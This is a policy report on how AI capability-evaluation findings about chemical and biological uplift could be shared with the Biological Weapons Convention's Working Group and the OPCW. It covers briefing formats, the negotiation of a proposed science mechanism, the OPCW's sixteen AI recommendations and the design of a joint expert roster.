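How much delegates can learn from a briefing also depends on its form. The safest form covers only methods. An institute could explain how it runs a trial and why it uses a harmless substitute, and countries without an institute could learn to read test results or begin testing models themselves. This would make a sensible first briefing, before developers and governments had agreed to share more. But delegates would learn nothing from it about how dangerous current models are, and after a year or two they would stop sending experts. Even a methods briefing needs some clearance, because test questions have to stay private.

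Aggregated results would show how the leading models are changing as a group, which separate system cards can't. Without naming any company, an institute could report how many of the leading models it tested in a year gave trained people significant help with a chemistry task, and how many had done so a year earlier. The institute would have to use the same test both times, which is hard when models improve quickly. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, some readers would guess which models had done worst, and an average could hide one model that gave far more help than the rest. Aggregation deals well with commercial objections but does little about classification, since officials can classify a total as easily as a single result.

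An oral briefing works much better as a supplement to a short agreed text than as a replacement for one. Some institutes would prefer to brief aloud and leave nothing on paper. A speaker can answer questions and adjust to the audience, but diplomats have to write down what was said and send it home. The information would still spread, in 100 different sets of notes, and the uncertainty ranges would be the first thing lost. Small delegations that had sent nobody would get it second-hand.

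Delegates could study a longer document in a secure reading room without copying it. The OPCW's rules already allow information to be shown only on a screen or only for the length of a meeting, so a reading room in The Hague would need few new procedures. One in Geneva would need a host, because the ISU has neither the space nor the staff. A country's diplomatic mission would be a poor substitute if some delegates refused to enter it. Readers would still remember what they learned, so a reading room suits material that is commercially sensitive or easy to misquote, but not instructions for making something dangerous. It also favours countries that can send someone able to understand a technical paper.

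For the BWC, the best starting point is probably a written summary of aggregated results, containing nothing that would be dangerous if published, followed by questions to the testers. The OPCW could receive more detail about individual models under its existing confidentiality classes. In both places, delegates would have to take the institute's word that the summary was fair, and some would have political reasons to doubt it. The journal's reviewers checked this in 2022. For a treaty body, a few security-vetted specialists from different regions could read the closed annex and state in writing whether the summary matched it.

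## Briefing the Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group and support unit

An institute with a cleared summary still needs a way to present it to BWC delegates. The Working Group has no agenda item for AI test results, and no rule gives an institute or a company the right to speak. Institutes and companies can still present their results to delegates in Geneva in at least five ways, none of which requires a change to the treaty.

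| Route | Who must agree | Who listens | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat in a national delegation | That country's government | All delegations in open meetings, a few in closed groups | Webcast, automatic transcript and list of participants; nothing public from closed groups |
| Working paper | The government that submits it | Whoever reads it | A numbered UN document, listed in the session's report |
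| Invited guest | The chair and, in practice, every state party | All delegations | At least a mention in the session's report |
| Side event | The organiser and the ISU, which handles arrangements | Whoever comes, often over lunch | A listing online and whatever the organiser publishes |
| UNIDIR and ISU technical briefing | UNIDIR and the ISU | Delegates and outside experts who attend | UNIDIR's summary |

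### The routes open today

A seat in a delegation is the easiest to arrange. Governments register their own delegates through a UN website, according to UNODA's page for the August 2026 session, and other countries have no say in the choice.

A specialist in the room can help delegates discuss technical questions. On 18 August, delegates were arguing over whether scientific advisers should declare conflicts of interest. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a Canadian delegate with a scientific background explained that scientists make such declarations all the time and that the aim isn't to punish anyone. The American delegate later made the same point. An AISI biologist on the British delegation could similarly correct a misreading of a test result.

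That biologist would be speaking for Britain, though, and would have little time. In February the chair gave each delegation three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two for its second, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Three minutes is long enough to read out a short summary of the 2025 laboratory trial but not to take questions on it. Comments must also address the paragraph under discussion, and much of the bargaining happens in private.

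A working paper lasts longer. The August session received only one, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The December 2025 session received four, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). A paper on AI tests would stand out among so few, but there may be so few because delegations are busy with the Working Group's draft report. Delegations don't have to discuss every paper a country submits, and Iran used the last minutes of the August session to remind them of its own. A developer can't submit a paper, so it would need a government willing to present the findings and answer for them.

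Inviting testers as guests is harder. The BWC Working Group (2023) confirmed its rules of procedure at its first session, including rule 44, which covers outsiders. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair listed those who had attended under this rule at the closing meeting in August: two countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty, one that has done neither, UN bodies, four agencies and regional organisations, and 33 non-governmental organisations. A safety institute fits none of these categories because it belongs to a government, and a company fits them poorly.

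At earlier BWC expert meetings, outside scientists spoke as "guests of the meeting" at the chair's invitation. Ambassador Meyer could try inviting guests in the same way, but the Working Group acts by consensus, so one objection could keep a guest out. Russia is the most likely to object, since CBW Events records that it has continued to oppose letting observers address BWC meetings.

Non-profit testers such as SecureBio could attend as non-governmental organisations, which have a small role in the annual meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled an informal session on the second day for their statements. That session presumably never took place, because the meeting closed after one day.

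A side event suits a developer best, because the developer can speak in its own name and for as long as the room is available. But the format let officials avoid an awkward question at the American event on AI verification in December 2025, and nothing they said became part of the official proceedings.

The most promising route is the series of Technical Briefs on new technologies and the treaty that UNIDIR and the ISU run together. As part of the series, they held two discussions alongside the Working Group on 20 and 21 August. UNIDIR (2026) reports that speakers at the second presented practical tools. The World Health Organization showed one that helps countries find gaps in their biosecurity rules. King's College London and VERTIC, a research group that specialises in verification, had worked through hypothetical weapons programmes to see which monitoring measures would detect them.

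RAND presented its risk index of AI tools for biology at the same event. This appears to be the closest BWC delegates have come to an organised briefing on how dangerous particular AI systems are. But RAND was rating specialised design tools, and UNIDIR mentions no safety institute or AI developer among the speakers. AISI could easily present its published results in the same series, without a vote by states.

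Attendance could be a problem. Both discussions fell on days when small groups were negotiating the draft report, and CBW Events notes that several delegations had just one person available most of the time. Those are often the countries that would learn most from a briefing. Diplomats also change posts every few years, so one good briefing would not be enough. Before 2022, organisations put considerable effort into teaching delegates how scientific advice works, but perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still attending by February 2026.

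A government could combine two of these routes to offset the weaknesses of each. It could submit the written summary as a working paper, which creates a record, and have the testers answer questions at a UNIDIR and ISU briefing held outside the negotiating weeks. Speakers at the first August discussion said that, in their experience on the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, scientific advice has an effect only after someone translates it for diplomats, and that short texts and informal briefings help.

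### What the support unit may do with a finding

The ISU's mandate does not extend to acting on findings, though several proposals for sharing findings with it assume that it could. The 2006 Review Conference created the unit to do administrative work, and later conferences have renewed and extended its list of tasks. The ISU prepares meetings and documents, collects and distributes the yearly forms, helps states communicate with one another and with scientific bodies when they ask, and serves as the contact point for information that states submit. The 2022 Review Conference also decided that the ISU would service the Working Group, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces that decision.

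The ISU may therefore receive a finding from a state party. Nothing obviously prevents an institute or company from sending one directly, but the ISU's mandate focuses on states, so a careful official would probably ask the sender's government to submit it instead.

If Britain submits a working paper, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) posts it for everyone. But if a developer emails a test report and asks the ISU to pass it on, the unit has no clear authority to do so, and some member countries might accuse it of taking sides. Co-organising a technical briefing is safer for the unit because the speakers are responsible for the content.

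The ISU can organise a discussion of RAND's index, but assessing findings is outside its mandate, so it can't tell delegates whether to believe the ratings.

The draft report would enlarge the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). In February, delegates agreed on a paragraph that expands the ISU's role and leaves blanks for the number of new staff. Under the draft's sections on scientific advice, states would send the ISU the names of their appointed experts, but the new mechanism would judge the science.

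### How the proposed science mechanism would work

The ISU circulated Rev.7, the latest draft of the Working Group's report, on 27 August. One of its annexes would set up the proposed BWC science mechanism, with a large body for all countries and a small one for experts.

The Review Group is the large body, to which all states parties belong, as CBW Events (2025) reported from an earlier session. It would meet in Geneva for four days a year under a chair and two vice-chairs. The Review Conference would assign its topics, and states parties could approve others. AI test results would be properly discussed only if AI was among those topics, so a government that wants briefings should try to have it included in 2027.

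The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members, the same number as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. States would nominate them, but they would serve as individuals. All countries would share the cost. Under the draft, the committee would meet in Geneva twice a year for three days each time. In August, delegates agreed that it could also meet informally online as often as necessary, which would help with a fast-moving subject. They have not settled how to choose the experts.

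Temporary working groups would study particular subjects for a set period, and AI evaluation is an obvious candidate. States would normally get 60 days' notice before a group first met, but its members could agree to start sooner. Governments could help fund a group through voluntary contributions, so a country with a safety institute could offer to fund one on AI. In February, some delegations wanted only the Review Conference to create these groups, while the draft also let the mechanism's chair propose one in writing, which would go ahead unless any state objected. In August, delegates agreed on the paragraph about creating the groups.

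On 18 August, delegates argued at length over how often the mechanism should report. The draft called for a consolidated report in the year before each Review Conference. The US proposed a yearly report to the Meeting of States Parties instead. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea supported the change, and the British delegate said that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting. Russia replied that Article XII of the treaty already gives the Review Conference the job of considering new science. Iran wanted the committee's report to go through the Review Group to the Review Conference, and Cuba opposed sending it to the annual meeting.

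A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering five years. This helps anyone who wants to brief delegates on AI, because news would reach them yearly. But states still disagree over whether the annual meeting may take decisions, so it is unclear what they can do with a yearly report.

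If states adopt the mechanism, an institute's finding might move through it like this:

1. The institute's government clears a summary and gives it to its expert in the Review Group, or the institute simply publishes it.
2. The Reporting Committee considers it alongside other evidence. A member who works at an institute could explain it, or the mechanism's chair could give one of the testers written permission to attend as an observer.
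3. If the subject needs more work, a temporary working group on AI takes it up.
4. The committee's conclusions go to the Review Group, which reports to all states parties that year.
5. The Review Conference receives the finding again in the five-year compilation and decides whether to act.

The second step is the most uncertain. The draft keeps the committee's meetings closed, and one proposed rule would admit only observers who are citizens of BWC states parties. An Israeli scientist at a British institute would be excluded, because Israel has not joined the treaty. Delegates also disagreed in February over whether to name outside organisations that the mechanism should work with, such as the World Health Organization.

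The wording of the fourth step's legal basis could also cause trouble. Under the text the chair read out on 18 August, the mechanism would report on scientific developments to states parties "upon their request". A cautious chair might take this to mean that the experts must wait to be asked. The experts may not know of an unpublished finding worth asking about, and most governments won't.

### The rehearsal in Trieste

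At the academies' trial meeting on AI in Trieste in February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries acted as the BWC's scientific advisers. The meeting is the only direct evidence of how a scientific advisory body for the convention might handle AI.

The meeting is encouraging because it showed that a group one and a half times the size of the proposed Reporting Committee, and nearly as diverse as its size allowed, could work together on AI. But the group had little published research to draw on. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 had appeared only the month before, and the large laboratory trial was more than a year away. A committee that met today would have far more to read and more contradictory results to reconcile.

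The rehearsal also provides almost no evidence about the hardest part, which is what diplomats would do with the scientists' advice. Science academies organised it, so no delegation could block a sentence or refuse to receive the report. It is still good evidence that scientists from many countries can discuss AI and biological weapons productively.

### Seven leading models a year

Even a well-run mechanism would be slow compared with AI development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time between changes of the leading model was about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about seven times in a yearly reporting cycle (52 ÷ 7) and about 37 times in a five-year one (260 ÷ 7). These estimates are rough, because a few models that led for much longer would lower the true count.

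Suppose an institute starts testing a model on the day the model takes the lead, and needs eight weeks to finish the tests and clear a summary. If the summary is equally likely to be ready at any point in the year, the average wait for a yearly meeting is 26 weeks. By then, an average of 34 weeks have passed since testing began, and the lead has changed about five times. If only the Review Conference can consider the finding, the average wait is two and a half years and the lead has changed about 20 times.

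A temporary working group would be quicker, but it needs 60 days' notice to meet, and a leading model is typically overtaken in seven weeks. Unless its members agreed to meet early, the group would typically first meet after the model it was formed to examine had been overtaken.

This is less damaging than it sounds. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last, or better at something unrelated to biology. If a test shows that a model can help a beginner with a laboratory task, the finding also remains useful as a minimum, because later leading models can probably help too. A finding that a model can't help may be out of date within months, so a delegate who hears one should first ask when the test took place.

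Another reason not to dismiss old results is that copies of open-weight models stay in circulation after better models appear. A yearly report could usefully record which capabilities had become available to anyone with a suitable computer, even if newer models had surpassed every model it covered.

Governments would still have to send urgent warnings directly to each other, because the yearly report and a temporary group would both be too slow. The mechanism could explain the wider pattern later.

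### Where the negotiations stood in early December 2026

States have not yet agreed to create the mechanism. As of 4 December, the August session was the latest formal stage of the talks, because neither the Working Group's tenth session nor the 2026 Meeting of States Parties had begun.

That session ended with 93.5% of the draft agreed, according to the ISU's calculation, up from 75% at the end of February. The 93.5% includes text that delegates have accepted in a formal meeting, marked in green, and text they have accepted only in informal talks, marked in yellow. Adding the text in square brackets, which mark competing proposals, brings the total to 98.2%.

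The figure makes the draft look closer to adoption than it is. It measures the amount of text, so a page of routine procedure counts for more than a two-word dispute that could block the whole report. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional. At a meeting on 20 August, the chair reminded delegations that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" and predicted that they would reopen green text in December (United Nations, 2026, meeting transcript).

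Yellow text also proved unreliable. On the first day of the session, delegations refused to publicly confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what informal talks were for, then ended the day early and told delegates to decide whether they wanted to be serious.

The words "by consensus" held up the most progress. They appear in brackets in several places, including paragraphs on the science mechanism, and their effect on AI findings would depend on where they ended up. If the experts themselves had to reach consensus, one member could keep an unwelcome test result out of a report. Some delegations that favoured consensus in February would accept a report that set out the experts' differing views. Speakers at the UNIDIR discussion said the OPCW's board and similar bodies have found such reports useful. This format would also suit AI evaluation, where specialists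 often draw different conclusions from the same trial.

Delegates also disagreed about the powers of the annual meeting, funding for international cooperation, and limits on technology transfer. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. It also reports that their ministers agreed a week before the August session to cooperate more closely on the BWC. But the United States also raised objections at the session, according to the record.

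Russia declined to confirm sentences on the mechanism's leadership and on replacement experts until other delegations confirmed an unrelated paragraph, which it said they had already accepted informally. It opposed giving the annual meeting a say over the committee's reports and saw no need for a paragraph on experts' conflicts of interest. On the last day, it asked for brackets around an entire paragraph on the mechanism because the paragraph was linked to the question of consensus.

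Iran's main concern about scientific advice was that states, sitting in the Review Group, should consider the committee's work before anyone sent recommendations to the Review Conference. That order would let governments soften an AI finding before the Review Conference saw it. Iran also considered the compromise text on technology transfer premature.

The US agreed with most Western countries on the issue that matters most for AI, and wanted scientific reports every year. But it alone refused any reference to geographical or gender balance among the experts. It questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification and was not ready to accept the text on technology transfer. It also objected to wording that would let donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, pay into a cooperation fund. If the same view prevailed for temporary working groups, the EU could not help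 fund one on AI.

Delegates will have five working days at the December session to settle all this, and UNODA lists the venue as the Tempus Building, a temporary structure where the Working Group has often met. CBW Events credits some of August's progress to the small meeting rooms one floor below the main hall, and thinks the groups would have worked less well in the Tempus Building.

Even if states agree in December, the Review Conference in 2027 would still have to adopt the mechanism, choose the committee's members and assign topics. Meyer has warned that if states leave the preparations until then, parts of the package might not take effect until the following Review Conference in 2032. The mechanism's chair is also supposed to draw up the list of committee members before the conference, but there won't be a chair until the conference creates the mechanism. A one-off arrangement for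 the first committee would solve this.

Some delegates have already begun to wonder about using another forum if the talks fail. A government with an AI safety institute could offer a working paper and a technical briefing in 2027 whatever happens in December, because neither depends on the draft report. Delegates' questions would show what a permanent mechanism needed to cover.

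## Sharing findings with the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW already has a Scientific Advisory Board, rules for confidential papers and a way to circulate documents to every member, so a government could send it an AI finding without waiting for a new body. A temporary group of experts under the board, unconnected with the BWC's Working Group, has also studied AI. Its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations. Several would bring the OPCW closer to AI developers, but none includes a request to send it the results of capability evaluations.

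### Who could receive a finding

The Director-General is the obvious person to receive a finding, and a case from February 2026 shows what she could do with it. Five European governments, including Britain, France and Germany, had concluded from samples that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a frog. They sent their conclusion to Fernando Arias, who was Director-General until July. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he replied that a toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He shared the letters and three Russian diplomatic notes with all members through Catalyst, the OPCW's online system for circulating documents.

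A government could send an AI finding by the same route. The Director-General might reply with a reminder of what the treaty covers, and every member would receive both together. This route suits a summary with no hazardous information. A more detailed paper would have to go through the OPCW's confidentiality procedures and would reach fewer readers.

She has less freedom when members suspect one another of breaking the treaty. Arias told the Executive Council, after alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this". He was talking about investigations, so his comment doesn't rule out circulating a paper or asking scientists for advice. But she would be going well beyond her role if she announced that a country had violated the treaty by letting a company release a dangerous model.

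The Technical Secretariat could use a finding in its own work, for instance to teach inspectors what AI-assisted chemistry might look like at an industrial site. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported platform that scans scientific publications, patents and news, mainly to find technology that inspectors could use. The platform can't pick up unpublished test results.

The Scientific Advisory Board is better placed to judge what a finding means, but it meets rarely. After its April 2025 session, the next was due on 5–8 May 2026 (OPCW, 2025). A finding that arrived just after the April session would have waited more than a year for the full board, unless a temporary group took it up. The Director-General responds to the board's reports in notes to the Executive Council. In his June 2025 note, Director-General Arias already described AI as one of the technologies reshaping organic chemistry (OPCW,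 2025).

The Executive Council can discuss a finding and ask the Secretariat to do more work on it. Members would not need a new agenda item, because the agenda for the July 2025 session had one item on the board and another on emerging technologies (OPCW, 2025).

The National Authorities would take most of the practical action. More than 200 delegates from 141 countries attended their annual meeting in November 2025, where AI was among the priorities. If a finding concerned untrained people making poisons, these delegates would be a better audience than the Council because they could talk to chemical suppliers in their own countries.

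### How the OPCW came to study AI

In 2012, the Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of chemical databases. It included a section on big data and AI in its 2018 report and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. The Secretariat became more active in 2024, when Arias met ten outside experts on 22 and 23 April to discuss what AI could do in chemistry and how it might develop. The AiXist Consortium (2025) lists Google DeepMind among the participants.

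That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat. Its 190 participants came from 46 countries, about a quarter of the OPCW's members, but all five of its regional groups took part. A later note by the OPCW (2025) describes discussions of AI's risks and of how developing countries could share in its benefits. Those countries would probably be more willing to support an exchange of test results if it came with some practical help.

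Arias had announced in July 2024 that he would set up the temporary group on AI. Its 15 members came from 14 countries, and its mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. They met in the Netherlands in April and September and in Shanghai in June, with regular online meetings in between. Invited experts gave 13 of the 26 presentations they heard, the group's own members gave ten and Secretariat staff gave three. The EU and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. China's support is encouraging for an exchange of findings, because China is outside the institutes' network.

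Shanghai also hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which brought together Chinese officials and the OPCW's deputy director-general, Odette Melono. According to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*, Arias described AI's benefits for industry but also the need to reduce the risk of misuse, including by people acting without government support.

As background in its report, the group described the work of Britain's AI Security Institute and of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also drew on draft guidance from the American institute when discussing signs of misuse. It named no institute or frontier developer in its 16 recommendations. The OPCW gives only examples of the subjects presented, such as robotics, molecular design, chemical detection and simulated training, and these don't show whether any of the 13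 invited experts worked for an institute or a frontier developer.

### The six recommendations closest to an exchange

Recommendation 1 is that the OPCW continue to monitor AI after the group's mandate ends. Secretariat staff could write periodic assessments, or the OPCW could convene experts or set up small groups of board members. Monitoring is needed because many advances that matter to chemists now happen outside chemistry, where an organisation of chemists may not notice them. Safety institutes could fill part of that gap by presenting their results, most easily at an expert meeting like the one in April 2024.

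Recommendation 2 concerns automated laboratories. A cloud laboratory uses robots at the provider's site to carry out instructions sent over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to do next. Officials who look for chemical weapons programmes have traditionally watched for purchases of chemicals and equipment. Someone who designed a molecule with AI and paid a remote laboratory to make it might buy neither, so the group warned that monitoring purchases may give only partial information.

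The group wants the OPCW to talk regularly to the companies and universities that develop these laboratories, assess the technology from time to time, and run exercises on realistic uses. Such an exercise could be close to a capability evaluation. For example, OPCW chemists could choose a harmless substance, and an institute could test whether an AI agent can order it from a cloud laboratory without raising suspicion. This would combine the chemists' knowledge of whether the substance is a fair stand-in for a weapon with the testers' knowledge of how to get the best performance out of the agent. No one has proposed this exercise, but it is probably the most useful joint project that the recommendations would allow.

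Under recommendation 3, the Secretariat would strengthen its ties with outside organisations. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but argued that the OPCW should do more than watch, for instance by contributing to certification standards. The group's list of possible partners includes UN bodies, member countries and non-governmental organisations. AISI belongs to a member country's government, so the Secretariat could reasonably contact it. The list doesn't include AI companies, but it isn't exhaustive.

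Under Recommendation 4, the Secretariat would keep a list of companies and open-source projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. Some of these tools use retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients. The Secretariat would give special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and would tell their makers about the risks. The group also discussed what makers could do, including verifying users, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing their models for dangerous abilities before release.

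The list would resemble RAND's index of biological tools and have similar problems. Somebody would have to update it constantly. A list of powerful tools available without identity checks would also help a poisoner, so the Secretariat would have good reason not to publish it in full. The list would mainly cover specialised chemistry software, whereas institutes and large developers mostly test general-purpose models.

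Recommendation 5 calls for partnerships with AI researchers, chemists, publishers and journals to get AI developers talking to chemists and arms control experts. The group hoped developers would learn more about the treaty, the risks and the OPCW's work, so information would flow mainly from the OPCW to developers. The group cited earlier work with professional societies that helped spread ethical guidelines among chemists. Unlike those guidelines, which were public, test results are often confidential. The Secretariat could still use its meetings with developers to ask what their chemical tests had found.

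Under recommendation 6, the OPCW would draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI, so that national officials could recognise them. The group suggested four:

- making or acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms
- anonymous access to AI tools for sensitive queries
- rapid development of new precursors, the chemicals from which a poison is made

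A customs officer or the police might notice the first sign. The query patterns and the anonymous access would be visible mainly to the company running the tool, so national officials could do little with half the list unless companies told them what they saw. The group suggested workshops with experts from member countries to develop the list. It would be sensible to invite developers too, because some already employ specialists to respond to alarming queries. A list that flagged every medicinal chemist would be worse than no list, so an institute could help by testing how often the signs appear in ordinary research.

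Eight of the other ten recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing countries' declarations, training inspectors and identifying chemicals. The remaining two would help member countries. Recommendation 15 is for a training programme that would include information on the latest AI capabilities. Recommendation 16 is for a scheme pairing countries that are advanced in AI with others that are not, and the group modelled it on the OPCW's existing arrangement between chemical laboratories. Cleared test results would fit easily into the training programme, and a country with an institute could share its methods with a partner under the pairing scheme.

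### What became of the recommendations

Arias presented the report to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026. He told members it was already on the OPCW's website and said he hoped they would use it for further discussion. But the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it formally, and he then had to endorse it. The OPCW announced its "landmark report" on 11 March, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

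In April, the board's secretary and the group's vice-chair presented the findings. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the analysis as purely scientific and left political considerations to the Director-General and member countries. There appears to have been no public announcement since then that the board adopted the report or that Arias endorsed it before leaving office. Dallafior may therefore have inherited recommendations with no formal standing.

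At the Council's March session, Britain welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies (UK government, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). In October it called on members to update verification in light of new technology, including at the 2028 Review Conference (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). The same month, an American defence official discussed how AI and automated chemistry lower barriers, and the need to work with industry, at a London conference where Dallafior also spoke (Ministry of Defence, *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*).

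These speeches show interest, but neither the Council nor the Conference appears to have decided anything about the 16 recommendations. TASS's outline of the November Conference listed the budget, elections to the Council and a review of the treaty's implementation in 2025, but didn't mention AI.

The lack of a decision is a smaller obstacle than the OPCW's budget crisis and workload. The group addressed most of its recommendations to the Secretariat, whose staff could begin several of them, such as talking to developers, without a vote. But in March the Secretariat still had 19 unresolved questions about Syria's old chemical weapons programme and more than 100 possible sites to deal with, 20 of which it had visited since the previous March. A Director-General who had to choose would be right to put Syria first, so an exchange of AI findings has to take little enough money and staff time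 that she can do both.

### A standing exchange under existing powers

The exchange in the table is an illustration and does not come from any of the proposals. It uses the OPCW's existing powers and procedures, and the last column shows where it would need more.

| Step | Who does what | What it builds on | Need for a decision by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Director-General asks members with institutes for findings on specific questions about chemistry | Arias's expert meeting of April 2024 | None if replies are voluntary; compulsory reporting would need one |
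| Contact point | One Secretariat official deals with a named person at each National Authority | The National Authorities' existing role | None for current staff; the Conference would have to fund a new permanent post |
| Clearance | The sending government consults the developer and chooses a confidentiality class | The Confidentiality Annex | Only the sending government has to decide |
| Expert reading | A few chemists and AI testers write a page on what the finding means | The board's temporary groups | None for a temporary group, though somebody must pay for it |
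| Notice | The Director-General sends National Authorities a summary and suggests what they might check | Catalyst and the authorities' annual meeting | None for information and advice; new control lists or inspection duties would need one |

The wording of the request matters most. If the Director-General asked for anything relevant to AI and chemistry, she would probably receive system cards her staff could have downloaded. She could instead ask whether current models help a chemistry graduate plan a difficult synthesis, or whether an AI agent can get a remote laboratory to make a chemical it shouldn't. Institutes that had no answer would at least learn which tests the OPCW would find useful.

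The steps could fit together as follows for the invented trial of 60 chemistry graduates, in which those with AI wrote workable plans twice as often as those without it. Suppose the institute's government clears the restricted summary in June 2027 and sends it to The Hague. In July, two chemists and two AI testers discuss it online. The chemists consider whether the harmless substance was a fair substitute for a weapon, and the testers consider whether the groups were compared soundly. In August, the Director-General circulates the summary with the group's one-page opinion and suggests that National Authorities review how suppliers check their customers. At their annual meeting in November, the authorities compare what they have done.

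On that timetable, governments would receive the finding about two months after it was cleared, much sooner than through a yearly BWC report and in time for the 2028 Review Conference. Before the previous conference in May 2023, the board reported on developments in science and technology, and Arias responded in February 2023 in OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). If Dallafior follows the same practice, the board will probably do much of its work in 2027, so that would be a good year to begin.

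Institutes would soon stop sending summaries to The Hague if they heard nothing back. The expert readers could give each institute their view of whether its test resembled the real difficulties of making a chemical weapon, without revealing anything from inspections. This feedback would be valuable because chemical tests are much scarcer than biological ones.

Concerns about security could make a developer hesitate to share findings. Arias reported in March that the Secretariat had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous Council session, as well as an advanced malware campaign. The OPCW keeps its most sensitive information on computers that are cut off from outside networks, which protects it well against email attacks. A sender should still leave out anything the expert readers don't need.

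### Where it could fail

The OPCW may not have anyone to run the exchange. The AI group recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, but mainly so that the Secretariat could use AI itself. The Secretariat needs them to help process countries' declarations. About 90 countries submit these, nearly a third of them in non-standard formats that include handwriting, and staff have to type in the data from those by hand. A newly hired data scientist would probably start by digitising declarations, and the skills for that don't qualify someone to judge an uplift trial.

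As a cheaper option, the group's report suggested giving five to ten of the OPCW's existing experts advanced training in overseeing AI, so that they could liaise between technical staff and the rest of the organisation. One of them could become the contact point, and outside testers could do the technical reading. A government could also pay for a specialist. In March 2026, South Korea gave the OPCW €83,000 and Japan gave nearly €200,000 for its general activities, and sums of that size could at least cover a series of expert meetings. But if Britain both sent the findings and paid the person who read them, other members would have reason to doubt that person's interpretation.

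The Secretariat's mandate is clear enough for receiving and explaining information, but less clear for acting on it. A member that disliked the exchange could quote the AI group's statement that the OPCW has no mandate to govern AI misuse. The Director-General could answer that she is following developments in science, as her predecessors did for years with the board's help. That answer would be much weaker if the Secretariat rated commercial models or pressed companies to withdraw them. She should probably limit the notices to what a test found and what National Authorities might check, unless members agree to go further.

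Even with staff and a clear mandate, the exchange could fail because the findings are of no practical use. For example, a National Authority can't do anything about a model scoring ten points higher on a chemistry exam. A more useful finding would be that models now suggest a particular kind of unlisted ingredient, which the authority can act on provided the notice can describe the ingredient without giving away a recipe. Such findings may be rare, since the most useful details are often the most hazardous. The Director-General could try the exchange for two years and then ask National Authorities what they have changed because of it, and she should end it if they have changed nothing.

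## Setting up a joint roster of experts

Neither treaty body has the people to judge an AI finding without outside help. A joint roster would be a list of specialists, chosen and checked in advance, whom either body could call on. Nobody seems to have published a design for one, so the roster described here is an illustration based on the rules of bodies that exist or are under negotiation.

### What the experts would be for

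The roster's most obvious job is to interpret evaluation results. A few experts would read a summary, and sometimes its closed annex, then write a page on what the result means. The group would need someone who has done the laboratory work in question, someone who tests AI models, and someone who can judge whether a trial was large enough. They could take a few weeks, but they would have to keep confidential material secret.

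Briefing delegates takes different people, who can answer questions in plain language, preferably in more than one UN language, and who are credible in regions that distrust the countries doing the testing. Briefers don't need confidential material, and it is safer if they haven't seen any, because then they can't accidentally reveal it under questioning.

Investigating an alleged attack takes doctors, epidemiologists and people trained to collect samples and interview witnesses, and they may have to leave for a war zone at short notice. The UN Secretary-General already has a roster for this, which grew out of a 1987 General Assembly resolution. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the Secretary-General assembles a team when a country reports the use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. Since the BWC has no inspectors, this mechanism is the main international means of investigating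 a biological attack. But when the UN investigated chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, most of the team came from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. A team that already works together can probably leave sooner than one assembled from a roster.

AI would matter to such an investigation mainly if a suspect's computer contained conversations with a model. The team would then need a specialist in digital evidence and the developer's records, rather than someone who designs uplift trials. Governments could nominate a few such specialists to the Secretary-General's roster. A joint roster should not cover investigations, partly because a country accused of an attack would have a strong reason to challenge the experts on it, and those challenges would harm the routine readings.

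### How other bodies choose their members

| Body | Who chooses | Size and term | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's roster | Governments nominate; the Secretary-General picks a team for each case | Several hundred names, no standing team | Experts work for the Secretary-General during a mission |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Governments nominate; the Director-General appoints | 25, for three years, renewable once | Personal capacity |
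| OPCW working group on AI | The Director-General created it and appointed the chair | 15, for one year | Reported to the board |
| International AI Safety Report's expert panel | About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate someone | About 30, for one edition | Panel comments; independent writers control the text |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | 40, for three years | Personal capacity, with declared interests |
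| Proposed BWC Reporting Committee | Governments nominate; the Review Conference appoints | Up to 25, term left blank in the October 2025 draft | Personal capacity, with the rules on interests in dispute |

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the arrangement most worth copying. Governments choose people to comment on the drafts, but those people can't remove any text. Governments could similarly help decide which experts are on the roster but have no say over what they conclude.

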